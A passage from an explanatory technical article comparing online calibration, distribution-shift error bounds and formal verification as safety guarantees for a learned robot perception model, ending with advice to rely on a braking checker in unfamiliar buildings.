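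The input set is much easier to justify when the inputs are a few physical quantities, because engineers can defend a limit on speed or distance in a way they can't for corridors. One benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and it requires a safety property to hold throughout the bounded state space. Verification is therefore more useful for a small learned controller or checker than for the foundation model.

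### What a designer can promise

The three kinds of claim need different information and start to protect the robot at different times:

| Claim | Information needed | What it protects | When protection begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online calibration | The right answer after each input | The average error rate over time | Gradually, after mistakes |
| Breaking-point report | A calibration set and someone's estimate of the coming change | The error limit, up to a stated amount of change | With the first input, if the estimate is right |
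| Verification | The network's weights and a formula for the set | Every input in the set | With the first input, if it lies in the set |

The robot's designer can combine these guarantees. The designer can promise the planner an error rate of at most 10% if no more than 5.3% of images are new and the rest are like those in the calibration set. If the robot promptly learns the correct answers, the designer can also promise that the number of misses will be at most 10% of all checks plus 11, however the inputs change. The planner should separately count the prediction sets that contain both answers, because the error rate doesn't measure how often the robot stops.

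For the motors, the designer can rely on the checker's braking argument, which doesn't involve images and holds as long as the brakes and distance sensor stay within their stated limits.

None of this guarantees that the model's next answer in an unfamiliar building will be correct. Until people have checked enough answers there, the planner has to keep the robot safe even if every "clear" is wrong, for example by driving slowly and relying on the checker. If the checker can't sense a hazard, such as water on the floor, somebody has to walk the route first.
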